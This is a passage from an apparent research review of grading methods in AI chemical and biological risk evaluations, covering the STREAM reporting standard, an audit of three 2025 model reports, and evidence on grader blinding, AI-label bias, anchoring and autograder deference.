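The panels behind such findings can be very small. The *Section 2* notes mention two experts for the red-teaming on chemical risks, the same number as in OpenAI's pandemic exercise. Amazon's 2025 review of its Nova Premier model used three specialists and 120 prompts. If all three had scored every answer, one who consistently marked a point too low would have lowered the average by a third of a point, however many prompts were used. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shoufan and Damiani, which found that agreement among information security experts was especially poor in small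 panels.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists what a developer should report about a chemical or biological test. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting it fully. Three of the criteria concern human graders, and a parallel set covers autograders.

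| Subject | Minimum credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were, how the organisers recruited them, and any training |
| Grading process | What the instructions and rubric contained, and whether grading was blind | How many independent graders scored each item, and how the organisers settled disagreements |
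| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic suits the test |

STREAM assesses the report and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test. A developer can earn the minimum credit for the grading process by stating that the graders were not blinded, as long as the report also describes their instructions. This is sensible in a reporting standard, because penalising developers for this admission would encourage them to leave it out, but it means that a high STREAM score is not evidence of unbiased grading.

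Graders described as "blinded" may not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, or they may know that a model wrote it but not which one. Only the first arrangement protects a comparison between models and people. A developer could get credit for blinding with either, so a useful report would state what the organisers hid and how often graders guessed it correctly.

The standard illustrates each criterion with an example passage that McCaslin and colleagues invented to show good reporting. In one, three graders score the answers in random order without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They spend an average of eight minutes per question and disagree on 23 percent of the questions. Another passage reports a high agreement statistic of 0.81. These figures come from no real panel, so they are not evidence of how well specialists agree.

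In the invented procedure, graders discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and drop the answer if they still can't agree, which removes 7 percent of responses. In a real study, dropping these answers would also change the comparison if graders disagreed more about unconventional answers and models wrote more of those than people did. Reporting the exclusions separately for each condition would show whether this had happened.

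Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report. They would rarely need to withhold the number of graders or an agreement statistic.

The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not fully cover red-teaming or uplift studies, although McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the same requirements to matter for both and offer some preliminary guidance on uplift studies. The standard is therefore least developed for the methods that often depend most on specialists' opinions.

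### The audit of three model reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, used it to assess spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They published the results in October 2025 as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report.

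Individual tests scored much lower than this combined total suggests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's highest score on a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

None of the reports included a sample question from its benchmarks, which makes the grading hard to assess even when a report describes the graders well. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these required simple facts or reasoning and planning, a difference that matters because graders have much more discretion in scoring a plan than a fact.

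The audit also found that the choice of scoring method can hide a difference between models, even when no grader's opinion is involved. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

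Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of these tests, which biases the comparison in the model's favor.

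The auditors acknowledge that grading the reports involved subjective judgement. Two analysts separately assessed most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment of Google DeepMind's report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object. They excluded uplift studies and red-teaming, so their ratings do not cover Anthropic's trial of weapons planning. They also warn that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent current practice.

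### Expectations that blinding cannot remove

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 pointed out that participants in an uplift study nearly always know whether they are using AI. Participants who expect the model to help may work harder or trust its advice more, which may improve their results. Researchers call this an expectancy effect.

The interviewees described blinding the graders and data analysts as a partial remedy. It keeps graders' expectations from affecting the scores, but participants' expectations can still affect the plans they write. If confidence leads a participant to write a better plan, even a perfectly blinded grader will correctly give it a higher mark.

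Whether that counts as an error depends on what the study is for. Real attackers would also know that they were using AI, so a developer predicting what people will achieve with a model could reasonably include the effect, while one measuring the model's technical ability should try to exclude it. Paskov and colleagues leave both interpretations open but warn against comparing studies that set up different expectations.

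The interviews reveal little about practice inside AI companies. The researchers approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who took part worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies. Six of these were mainly about biology, and three were not expected to be published.

The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* list researchers' expectations as a threat to a trial. In one hypothetical case, a researcher who is enthusiastic about AI gives the AI group better training, or scores work more generously after learning that it was AI-assisted. Blind grading prevents the generous scoring but not the better training. The guidelines therefore call for researchers to report separately whether the participants, the staff running the trial, the graders and the analysts knew the group assignments.

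They also ask researchers to fix the rubric in advance, use it for every condition and set a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. This roughly means that more than 70 percent of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and the rest from graders' inconsistency and chance.

Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves considerable error in a single rating. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error is about 1.1 points, slightly more than the one-point gain that the Amazon study required. Trials that meet the minimum therefore still need several ratings per plan or a large number of plans. The *Principles and Guidelines* have not yet been tested in practice, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that following them improves research.

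### Regrading the laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues produced a large record of conversations between novices and language models. In February 2026, METR asked how researchers could search hundreds of pages of such conversations for wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attempt by SecureBio and RAND, which combined the conversations with participants' laboratory notebooks.

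They began with a planning step in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting laboratory work. This step had a known correct answer, and participants' choices were fairly easy to check in the notebooks. Of the 77 people with language models, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right.

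Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person had used in the final attempt. By this measure, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate in the hands-on work was 21 percent under the original count and 41 percent under the new one.

The new count makes poor advice a more likely explanation for the trial's weak result, and lack of manual skill now explains less of it. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper estimate because nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would also have failed in the laboratory.

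Blinding would not have prevented the original problem, because the criterion gave credit for requests that also included wrong materials. Graders needed a different criterion to see that about half of the 56 people had no chance of success.

Judging the advice in the conversations leaves more room for bias. Anyone who reads a conversation with a model knows the participant's condition. A reader who also knows that the participant failed may search harder for bad advice or blame the model for an ambiguous reply. Knowing which model replied could also bias the reader, because the study concludes that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the mid-2025 models made.

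It is unconfirmed whether the people who judged the advice knew the participant's outcome or the model's identity. Such knowledge would be less likely to bias the count of 29, which comes from comparing notebook entries with a known answer. For advice without a known answer, organisers could remove the model's name and end each extract before the participant tries the advice. They could then mix extracts from people who succeeded with those from people who failed.

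## Experiments on graders who know or guess that AI wrote the answer

A grader's prejudice for or against AI distorts an uplift study only if the grader knows or can guess which plans had AI help. Researchers have measured both the prejudice and the guessing in other fields, mainly medicine, software and scientific writing. None of the experiments below used weapons plans, so they suggest how large the problem might be in weapons grading but don't measure it.

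### What a source label does to a score

In a source-label experiment, everyone judges the same text and only the stated source changes. Any difference in scores beyond chance must therefore come from the label.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) summarises an experiment by Gai and colleagues. In it, 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company reviewed identical code. Some read that its author had used AI, and others read that the author had not. According to the news site Dataconomy, the engineers rated the author's competence at 6.80 out of 11 points when they read that the author had not used AI and 6.18 when they read that the author had, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations. The label had no significant effect on their ratings of the work itself, which averaged 7.02 and 6.90.

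Weapons graders mostly score the plan rather than its author, so the second result is more relevant. The first still matters when graders have to judge what the writer knew, as with the Amazon study's allowance for bare bullet points. A lower opinion of the writer could then reduce the completeness score, even if graders judged accuracy fairly.

A similar experiment at Microsoft, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), found no penalty. In it, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label changed the author's rated competence by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found.

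The same engineers did, however, give higher ratings to both the code and its author when the author was labelled a very senior engineer rather than a beginner. Organisers who compare experts with students, as OpenAI did in 2024, should therefore hide the writer's background, as well as the experimental condition, from graders.

Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the AI label, which appeared in a short message attached to the code. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer had noticed it. At least some had, since the engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the label and 7 of 236 on code without it.

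In medicine, the direction of the effect varies. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, researchers showed people medical advice labelled as written by a human, by AI, or by a human with AI help, with 350 people per label. People rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand. Advice labelled as written by a human with AI help was rated no better than advice labelled as written by AI alone. This matters for uplift studies because people and AI write most of the AI-assisted plans together.

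Physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* showed the opposite preference. They all received correct diagnostic advice, and they rated its quality higher when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. In *Human analysts or artificial intelligence?*, people also found the same report on an athlete more credible when they thought an AI system had produced it. The paper suggests that the report's structured, quantitative style made a computer seem a suitable source. By the same reasoning, a grader who suspects AI help might think better of a plan's calculations but worse of a section on avoiding the police.

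The experiment closest to weapons grading was in computer security. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports based on real warnings from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report came with a recommendation to treat the likelihood of an attack as medium or high, supposedly from either a senior human analyst or an established algorithm. The odds that a student disagreed were about 1.9 times as high when the recommendation was attributed to the algorithm. A student who disagreed with the human half the time would disagree with the algorithm about 66 percent of the time.

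The labels also gave the two sources different credentials, 15 years' experience for the analyst and high accuracy scores for the algorithm, and some students may have reacted to that difference. The students rated the two sources as equally biased, even though they disagreed with one more often. Organisers who only ask graders whether they distrust AI may therefore miss a prejudice that affects the scores.

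There is less evidence on scientific writing. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 readers with machine learning expertise to rate research abstracts written by people, written by a language model, or written by people and edited by the model. About half the readers knew how each abstract was written. On a scale from -2 to 2, knowing this raised average trust in the human-written abstracts from 0.38 to 0.78 but barely changed it for the wholly AI-written ones (0.51 and 0.54).

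With so few readers, this result may be due to chance, but it illustrates how a label can bias a comparison without lowering any score. In an uplift study, raising the scores of plans that seem wholly human would hide a real benefit from AI, just as lowering the scores of plans that seem AI-assisted would.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, knew of no study that had tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They tested six AI reviewers instead, changing only the AI-use statement in 150 conference submissions. All six gave lower ratings on average when told that AI had done all the work. Disclosing only AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference. Autograders therefore need blinding too, particularly if some answers come entirely from a model.

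These experiments suggest that a label may have no effect or may shift ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. If plan scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of 0.3 is 0.6 points, more than half of the one-point gain that the Amazon study required. The direction is hard to predict for weapons graders because a high score is a sign of danger, so distrust of chatbots would lower scores and fear of them would raise scores.

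The mix of plans could also matter. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a study of Airbnb host profiles by Jakesch and colleagues. Readers trusted the profiles about equally whether all of them supposedly came from AI or all supposedly came from people. Trust in the AI profiles fell only when readers saw both kinds together, as graders in an uplift study do by design.

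### Whether expertise shrinks the effect

The penalty seems to be smaller among graders who use AI themselves. In the experiment by Gai and colleagues, reviewers who had adopted AI tools rated AI users only 0.02 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.46 for reviewers who had not. At Microsoft, where no penalty appeared, 97.8 percent of participants used AI to write code. But people who already think well of AI are more likely to adopt it, so giving a sceptical virologist access to a chatbot might not change how they grade.

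There is much less evidence that knowledge of the subject helps. In van Gerwen and colleagues' experiment, students with more security experience disagreed less often with the recommendations, but this was an average across both sources, so it does not show that the label affected them less. The students' experience with machine learning made no detectable difference.

Organisers therefore can't assume that a doctorate and decades of relevant work protect a grader from this bias. They could choose specialists who often use language models, who might be less prejudiced. But these specialists may also be better at recognising AI text, which would make them harder to blind.

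### What clinical trials show about blinding

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer. In many trials, an outcome assessor judges whether patients have improved, and an assessor who knows which patients received the treatment may see the improvement they expect. An assessor's job is closer to a grader's than a code reviewer's is, because assessors and graders both produce the scores that a trial compares between groups.

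Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones. These odds ratios compare the odds of a bad outcome with and without treatment, so a lower number means more benefit. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A result below 1 means that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit.

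According to the review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes were on average 0.64 times as large when assessors were unblinded, with a plausible range from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors' judgements gave an odds ratio of 0.70, unblinded assessors' would then give about 0.45. For outcomes measured on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations, which would be nearly half a point on a rubric where scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

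Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three analyses of this kind, covering 83 trials, and found a smaller average exaggeration, a factor of 0.86, which would turn an odds ratio of 0.70 into 0.60. According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, unblinded assessors tended to rate treated patients too generously. People who assess a new treatment often hope it works. Weapons graders have no such shared hope, so the size of the error is more likely to carry over than its direction.

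A much larger project, MetaBLIND, found no such exaggeration. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses that each combined trials of the same medical question. For subjective outcomes judged by assessors, the average ratio was 1.01, with a plausible range from 0.86 to 1.18, and bias was not clearly larger for more subjective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* later found almost the same average, 1.00, in 858 trials that recorded harm from medicines.

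Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of the same patients, so little differed except the assessors and what they knew. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may also have differed in size, patients or quality of methods. Any of these differences could hide an effect of blinding or create a false one. Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 studies that compared different trials and found an average of 0.82, but the only estimate of this kind that was adjusted for another difference in trial design was 1.04.

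MetaBLIND also counted trials with unclear blinding status as unblinded. If the true ratio for unblinded assessment were 0.86, but a third of the trials counted as unblinded had in fact used blinding, the measured ratio would be about 0.90. Moustgaard and colleagues mention such misclassification as one possible explanation for their result, along with other differences between trials.

Even without these problems, the two findings are fairly close. The lower end of MetaBLIND's plausible range is 0.86, the same as the average that Pitre and colleagues found within trials. Assessors could also produce an average near 1 if some groups favoured the new treatment and others opposed it. A developer can't rely on such errors cancelling out, because one panel usually grades the whole study.

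The comparisons within trials are better evidence for weapons grading, where the concern is whether a grader who knew a plan's condition would score it differently. But these comparisons are rarer, and the trials' organisers may have used both blinded and unblinded assessors because they already expected bias, so the average exaggeration could be too high for trials in general. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend blinding despite their own result. An uplift study could cheaply make its own within-trial comparison by asking a second panel to grade some of the same plans with the conditions shown.

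### How often people recognise AI writing

Hiding the label does little good if graders can recognise AI writing, and studies differ widely on how well they can. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 mental health clinicians read advice that experts had written for a Swedish newspaper and GPT-4's answers to the same questions. They guessed the source correctly 45 percent of the time, no better than chance. The machine learning experts in Akpinar and colleagues' study also did no better than chance, and recognised only 3 of 33 wholly AI-written abstracts.

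The abstracts came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so poor writing alone evidently does not reveal that AI wrote a text. Many readers relied on misleading signs. One attributed a person's needlessly complicated phrases to a language model, and another attributed a model's fluent summary to an educated researcher.

Other specialists have recognised AI text easily. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared advice on medicines from ChatGPT and from physicians. They were formally blinded, but all three could reliably tell the answers apart, which the paper calls "de facto unblinding". The evaluators were also authors of the paper, so they knew more about the study than an outside grader would.

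In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of AI-written research proposals and 72 percent of human-written ones. Research proposals resemble weapons plans more than newspaper advice does, because proposals and weapons plans both describe technical work that nobody has done yet.

Practice with language models may explain some of the difference between studies. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) tested five expert annotators on sets of 60 articles, half of them written by AI. Frequent users were good at detecting AI text even without special training. Weapons graders in late 2026 have probably read far more AI text than participants in older studies had, so chance-level detection a few years ago is weak evidence that blinding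 works today.

Most of these studies used text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but a participant in an uplift study may put a chatbot's facts in their own words or paste in whole paragraphs. Graders should find the pasted paragraphs easier to recognise, so blinding could fail most often for the participants who relied most on the model.

Language models may recognise AI text better than people do. The three best AI reviewers in the physics study classified all 32 proposals correctly, and one of them was asked about the proposals' origin only after rating them. An autograder may therefore be able to identify the source without being told. Organisers could also use a model to check their blinding, because if a capable model can't identify which plans had AI help, human graders probably can't either.

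### Measuring how well blinding worked

Organisers can ask graders to guess each plan's condition and then calculate Bang's blinding index, a measure used in clinical trials. It is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones within a condition:

*index = (correct guesses - wrong guesses) / all answers, including "unsure"*

Suppose graders see 60 AI-assisted plans. They correctly guess that 42 had AI help, wrongly guess that 12 did not, and are unsure about 6. The index is (42 - 12) / 60 = 0.5. A value of 1 means every guess was right, 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common, and -1 means every guess was wrong. If the 60 judgments were independent, the plausible range around 0.5 would be roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In practice it would be wider, because each grader makes many of them.

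Organisers need to calculate the index separately for each condition. If graders guess that every plan had AI help, the index is 1 for the AI-assisted plans and -1 for the internet-only plans. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that blinding had failed completely, even though the graders could not tell the plans apart.

As in the earlier model of a score, the bias is the markdown for suspected AI work multiplied by the difference in how often graders suspect AI between the two conditions. The index does not measure the bias itself.

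The table shows both calculations for the physics reviewers and for 63 university lecturers from a study of academic writing that the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) summarises. The table counts every answer that was not correct as a wrong guess.

| Judges | AI texts identified | Human texts identified | Index for AI texts | Index for human texts | Gap in suspicion | Distortion from a 0.4-point markdown |
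|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 57% | 64% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 21 points | 0.08 |
| Physics reviewers | 79% | 72% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 51 points | 0.20 |

The index for the whole panel can be close to zero even if one grader recognises nearly all the AI-assisted plans, because another grader with a mistaken idea of how chatbots write might get nearly all of them wrong. Calculating the index for each grader would reveal this, but the figures would be rough with only about 40 plans per grader, as in the Amazon study.

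Graders may guess from a plan's quality, so a high index does not prove that the blinding failed. Suppose they find no clues in the writing but assume that any plan they score above 5 had AI help. If 60 percent of the AI-assisted plans and 40 percent of the internet-only plans score above 5, the index is 0.2 for both conditions. In this example, AI improved the plans, and the graders based their guesses on scores they had already chosen.

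In a study by Franke Föyen and colleagues, clinicians rated the scientific quality of texts on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 2.93 to texts they believed were AI-written and 3.75 to texts they believed came from experts. The belief may have lowered the scores, or the clinicians may have found some texts poor and concluded that AI had written them, and it is hard to separate the two explanations. A reader in Akpinar and colleagues' study reasoned in the second way about a human-written abstract, calling it "not good academic writing perhaps written by an LLM".

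Whichever explanation is right, the clinicians' beliefs did not clearly lower the scores of the real AI texts, which averaged 3.46 for scientific quality, compared with 3.21 for the experts' texts. The clinicians guessed authorship no better than chance, so any points they took off for suspected AI work came off both kinds of text. If they had guessed as accurately as the physics reviewers, a similar deduction could have put the experts' texts ahead.

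Organisers can ask graders to explain their guesses to find out whether they are based on style or quality. A grader who cites repeated stock phrases has probably found a stylistic clue to the source, while one who cites an unusually sound calculation may be reacting to quality. Organisers could also ask people with no expertise in weapons to guess the source. They would have little idea whether the plan was technically sound, so correct guesses would more likely come from style.

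A grader who has to guess after each plan whether AI wrote it will start looking for signs of AI in the next one. Asking only after all the scores are in avoids this, but by then the grader may have forgotten most of the plans. A reasonable compromise is to ask at the end, showing each grader a random sample of the plans again.

### Ways to disguise the writing

Evidence on how to disguise AI writing is mostly indirect, and each method can change the content graders are meant to judge. A fixed template alters finished plans the least, because participants write under the same headings from the start. It hides differences in layout, but the headings also remind participants what a plan needs. Someone using only the internet might then include a stage they would otherwise have forgotten and a chatbot would have suggested, so the template can remove part of the chatbot's advantage that the trial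 is meant to measure.

Length limits have a similar drawback. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* describes a test in which the organisers suggested that clinicians write 150 to 250 words per answer but set no word limit for the AI. They stored each answer as anonymous text, labelled only with its case and question. An answer well over 250 words might still have revealed that AI wrote it. A strict limit for both would have prevented that, but it could also have cut useful detail.

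Removing telltale phrases, as the Amazon study did, or symbols usually leaves the choice of words and the order of ideas unchanged. Franke Föyen and colleagues made minor edits to GPT-4's answers to remove signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, and the clinicians then guessed at chance level whether AI had written them. The edits may not explain this result, because the study had no unedited version for comparison and GPT-4 had also been told to imitate a psychologist writing for a newspaper.

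Editing only the AI text could itself affect the grades. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to edit abstracts written by a person or a model. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing the source. The original source had no effect on these decisions, but the amount of editing was correlated with them. This does not prove that editing influenced the decisions, but organisers would be wise to edit every plan by the same rules.

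Paraphrasing every plan with a language model would disguise much more, because it would give them all a similar style. It could also damage the content most. A model might correct an error, complete a vague step or drop an essential number, any of which would change the plan's true score. Internet-only plans may improve most because they start out less polished, and this would make AI assistance look less useful than it was. A model with strong safeguards might also refuse to rewrite a weapons plan.

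In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers who didn't know the source gave abstracts edited by a model an average clarity rating of 0.82 on a scale from -2 to 2, and human-written abstracts 0.63. The gap could be due to chance, but if a rubric rewards clear instructions, a difference like this could lead to a higher actionability score.

A typist who copies the text exactly removes hidden data, unusual punctuation and formatting, but leaves the wording. If the typist rewrites the text instead, this can disguise the style, but it carries the same risks as paraphrasing by a model and may be less consistent from one plan to the next. Both methods require another person to read hazardous material, and hundreds of long plans would take weeks.

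Asking participants to disguise their own writing seems to achieve little. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), only some writers saw a warning about AI detection. Judges then had to choose which of two texts a person had written, and they picked the warned writer's text 54 percent of the time. In an uplift study, disguising their style would also take up some of the participants' limited planning time.

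The best starting point is probably a fixed template, with light editing by people who don't know which condition each plan came from. If graders can still recognise many of the AI-assisted plans, organisers could test paraphrasing on a small sample. A specialist outside the grading panel could compare each original with its paraphrase and list every change to a fact, quantity or step. Organisers should reject paraphrasing if such changes are common, or if they improve plans from one condition more than the other.

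## Experiments on first scores, length and fluent writing

Graders who don't know which plans had AI help can still misjudge them. They may move their scores towards an earlier score they have seen, and long or fluent writing may make a plan look better than it is. The effect of writing is the more direct threat to an uplift study, because AI-assisted answers tend to be longer, as they were in OpenAI's trial. An earlier score distorts the comparison between conditions only if it already favours one of them.

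### How an earlier number pulls a judgement

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to produce the number 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then asked for a best estimate. The estimates moved towards the number on the wheel, although it was obviously arbitrary (described in Englich, 2006, *Blind or Biased?*).

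Professionals show the same effect. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents and students toured a house and valued it, and the listing price influenced both the agents' and the students' valuations. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later reported an anchoring index of 67 percent for estate agents. The index divides the difference between two groups' estimates by the difference between the numbers they saw. At 67 percent, agents who saw a price $100,000 higher than another group would value the house about $67,000 higher. Some of this may be reasonable, since a listing price usually reflects something about the house.

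In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether sentencing demands influence lawyers even when the number is presented as random. Practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, read about a shoplifting case and a demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that the demand was a random number. In another experiment, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give either three or nine. Of these junior lawyers, 79 percent called the number irrelevant to their decision. In both experiments, participants still gave longer sentences after the higher number.

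In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues put the effects in the paper's three experiments at 0.71 to 0.83 standard deviations, with small samples of 39 to 52 people each. Across all the legal studies, the average difference was 0.91 standard deviations in those that compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one, and 0.58 in those that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none. Legal professionals were slightly less affected than lay people, but that difference could be due to chance. There were also signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

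Later evidence supports anchoring in general more than it supports the dice experiments. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after correction for unpublished studies, but random numbers had a smaller effect or none. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports had suggested.

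A colleague's score is not random and looks highly relevant, so the weaker results for random numbers are little reason to expect weak anchoring in grading. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience who considered a prison sentence of either 12 or 34 months, proposed by a computer science student. Judges who considered the higher proposal gave sentences almost 8 months longer on average, which is about 36 percent of the 22-month difference between the proposals (the anchoring index).

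A danger threshold could also act as an anchor. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much compensation to award for a serious injury. Judges who first had to rule on whether the claim exceeded a legal minimum of $75,000 awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who did not. Similarly, a weapons grader who knows that the developer's limit for mass casualties is 4 percent may give lower estimates than one who doesn't. Organisers can easily avoid this by not telling graders the threshold.

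Warning graders about anchoring is a less dependable protection. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt that found evidence against an earlier claim that forewarning changes how far people adjust from a starting number they came up with themselves. Another found that anchoring was robust but that findings on what strengthens or weakens it deserve caution. Organisers can't easily screen out susceptible graders either. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures don't reliably identify such people.

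### Seeing a colleague's score

Suppose one grader gives a plan 3 out of 10, and a second grader working alone would give it 6. If the second grader sees the 3 and moves 36 percent of the way towards it, as the judges' sentences suggest, the second score becomes 4.9 and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.9. Under the Amazon study's rule, nobody would call in an extra grader, and the plan's average would be 4.0 instead of 4.5. The panel's inter-rater agreement would also look better than it was.

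Anchoring can also pass one grader's prejudice on to another. If the first grader takes 0.4 points off suspected AI work and an unprejudiced second grader scores the plan separately, the average score falls by 0.2 points. If the second grader sees the first score and moves towards it by the same 36 percent, the average falls by 0.27. The same could have happened in OpenAI's trial, where the second specialist only confirmed scores.

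Group discussion exposes graders to several numbers at once. *Combined anchoring* (2021) tested 475 German law students who read sentencing recommendations from both the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations influenced the sentences, and their order had no effect. The results best fitted the idea that each recommendation swayed different people. Different scores could likewise sway different graders in a panel like RAND's, where the harshest and most lenient graders spoke first. The lack of an order effect is weak evidence that starting with the harshest grader did not cause the half-point fall in RAND's scores, but the students didn't face the social pressure of a meeting.

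RAND's graders scored the plans privately before they met. If a panel discusses a plan before anyone has scored it, there are no independent scores, so nobody can measure what the discussion changed. Organisers could lock the private scores and use them to compare the conditions. They could then hold a discussion to find misreadings, and let graders correct a score only if they name the passage they misread.

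Rewarding graders for agreeing with each other may lead them to give too much weight to length and polish. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), three or four blinded graders scored each essay independently. The researchers told them that their chances of a bonus would rise if their scores resembled those of other graders. This discourages careless work, but it also gives graders a reason to guess what others will think. They may base those guesses on length and polish because both are easy for everybody to notice.

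### Checking an autograder's proposed mark

Organisers could save specialists' time by having an autograder propose a mark for them to check. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested a similar arrangement with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's work, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and told others that an AI system had.

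The teachers left much of the three-point error in the proposed marks uncorrected. When the proposed mark was too low, their own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labeled as AI's. The AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22 percent, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the proposed mark was too high, the average error was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

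No group marked the work without a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from anchoring. Some of it may have come from teachers disagreeing with the official standard. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment planned for autumn 2025, includes such a group. It randomly assigns teachers to see no suggestion, an AI's suggested grade, or the suggested grade with a short reason.

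The teachers' task was also much easier than a weapons grader's, because they only had to notice that the total did not match the list. If specialists defer to low autograder scores as these teachers did, they will score some dangerous plans too low. Younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology deferred most clearly to low AI marks, although some differences between groups were uncertain. Recruiting specialists who often use language models might therefore reduce prejudice against AI-assisted plans but make an autograder's mistakes harder to catch.

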